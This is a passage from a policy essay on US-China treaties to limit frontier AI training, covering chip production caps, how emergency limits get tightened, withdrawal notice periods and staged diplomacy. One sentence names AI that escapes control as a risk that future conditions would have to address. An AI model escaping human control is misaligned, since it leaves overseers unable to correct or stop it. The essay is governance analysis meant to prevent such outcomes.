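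Special treatment for military computing would weaken this principle. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, and without that concession armed forces would probably refuse to take part. But the least inspected sites would then be the ones where other governments most expect cheating.

### Limits that tighten

A fixed limit becomes less effective as chips accumulate, which is why the response window in Gan's model shrinks even when everyone complies. Suppose a country's declared sites hold a million H100s, enough to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in 33 days. If its chips quadruple in a year, the same run takes about eight days. If algorithms also become three times as efficient, training a model of the same ability takes less than three days.

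MIRI's draft lets the Executive Council limit the annual production of AI chips to what is needed for replacement and modest growth. Chips last three to six years, so replacing them takes between a sixth and a third of the stock each year. If the stock quadruples, as Gan assumes, it also needs new chips equal to three times its original size. Limiting production to replacement alone would therefore be a severe cut, to a tenth of that total or less. The cut would be less drastic if the stock were growing more slowly, but it would still be large, and chipmakers and their customers would fight it. The limit should count computing capacity instead of chips, because otherwise each new generation of chips would raise the capacity it allows.

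The procedure for tightening the limits matters as much as the limits themselves. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The United States or China could let it lapse, and whichever country gained more from having less time to respond would have a motive to do so. A safer clause would tighten the limits on a fixed schedule unless both countries agreed to relax them.

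### Leaving the agreement

A notice period gives other governments extra warning if the departing state keeps to the limits until the period ends. In Gan's main example, a follower two years into a pause needs 5.7 months to catch up. If it gave four months' notice and complied in the meantime, the leader would have nearly ten months to respond.

Lennart Finke, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal for a different reason. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has just obtained enough chips to match the permitted training limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so with a longer notice period the outsider could catch up before members were free to leave. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile in an earlier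 survey of 86 agreements. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

He would also end the agreement's first phase after five years. By then, a new organisation should have proposed conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke recognises that a fixed date has a weakness, because companies that expect the limits to expire can prepare for that day. If they prepare by buying chips, a race begins when the limits end.

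MIRI would require a departing state to give twelve months' notice and to hand over or disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every chip cluster above the 16-chip line. Other members could still attack its projects afterwards. These terms would protect the remaining members very well if departing states obeyed them. But a government that wanted to leave because it feared a rival would be very unlikely to surrender its chips first. It would do better to cheat secretly, which would give the other members no notice. Finke's terms are more likely to keep a dissatisfied government inside the rules until it leaves, so they are more useful as a source of warning.

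North Korea showed how little a notice period can guarantee. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, then suspended the announcement a day before the required ninety days' notice ran out. In January 2003 it left, claiming that it had only one day of notice left to serve. Many members, including the United States, still do not accept that the withdrawal was valid, but North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006 anyway. A treaty can at least close that loophole by requiring a full new notice period whenever a state suspends or withdraws its notice.

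### Washington and Beijing

As of December 2026, the United States and China have no agreement to limit AI training, count chips or allow inspections of data centres, despite the proposals written for the September summit. In their closest commitment, from 2024, they agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That restricts one use of AI but does not limit the capacity to build it.

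MIRI's staged plan would build on that commitment. The leaders would first promise not to strike first with AI cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or election systems. Their officials would then set up secure lines, tell each other every year where their large data centres are and what their most consequential systems can do, and give advance notice of big training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after these steps.

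The sequence is sensible diplomacy, but it takes time. Each month before the limits begin, there are more chips for inspectors to find later, and the best published models get closer to the danger threshold. MIRI lists tracking chips, researching on-chip controls and training inspectors among the things governments could start now, before a treaty, and each country could do much of this without the other's consent.
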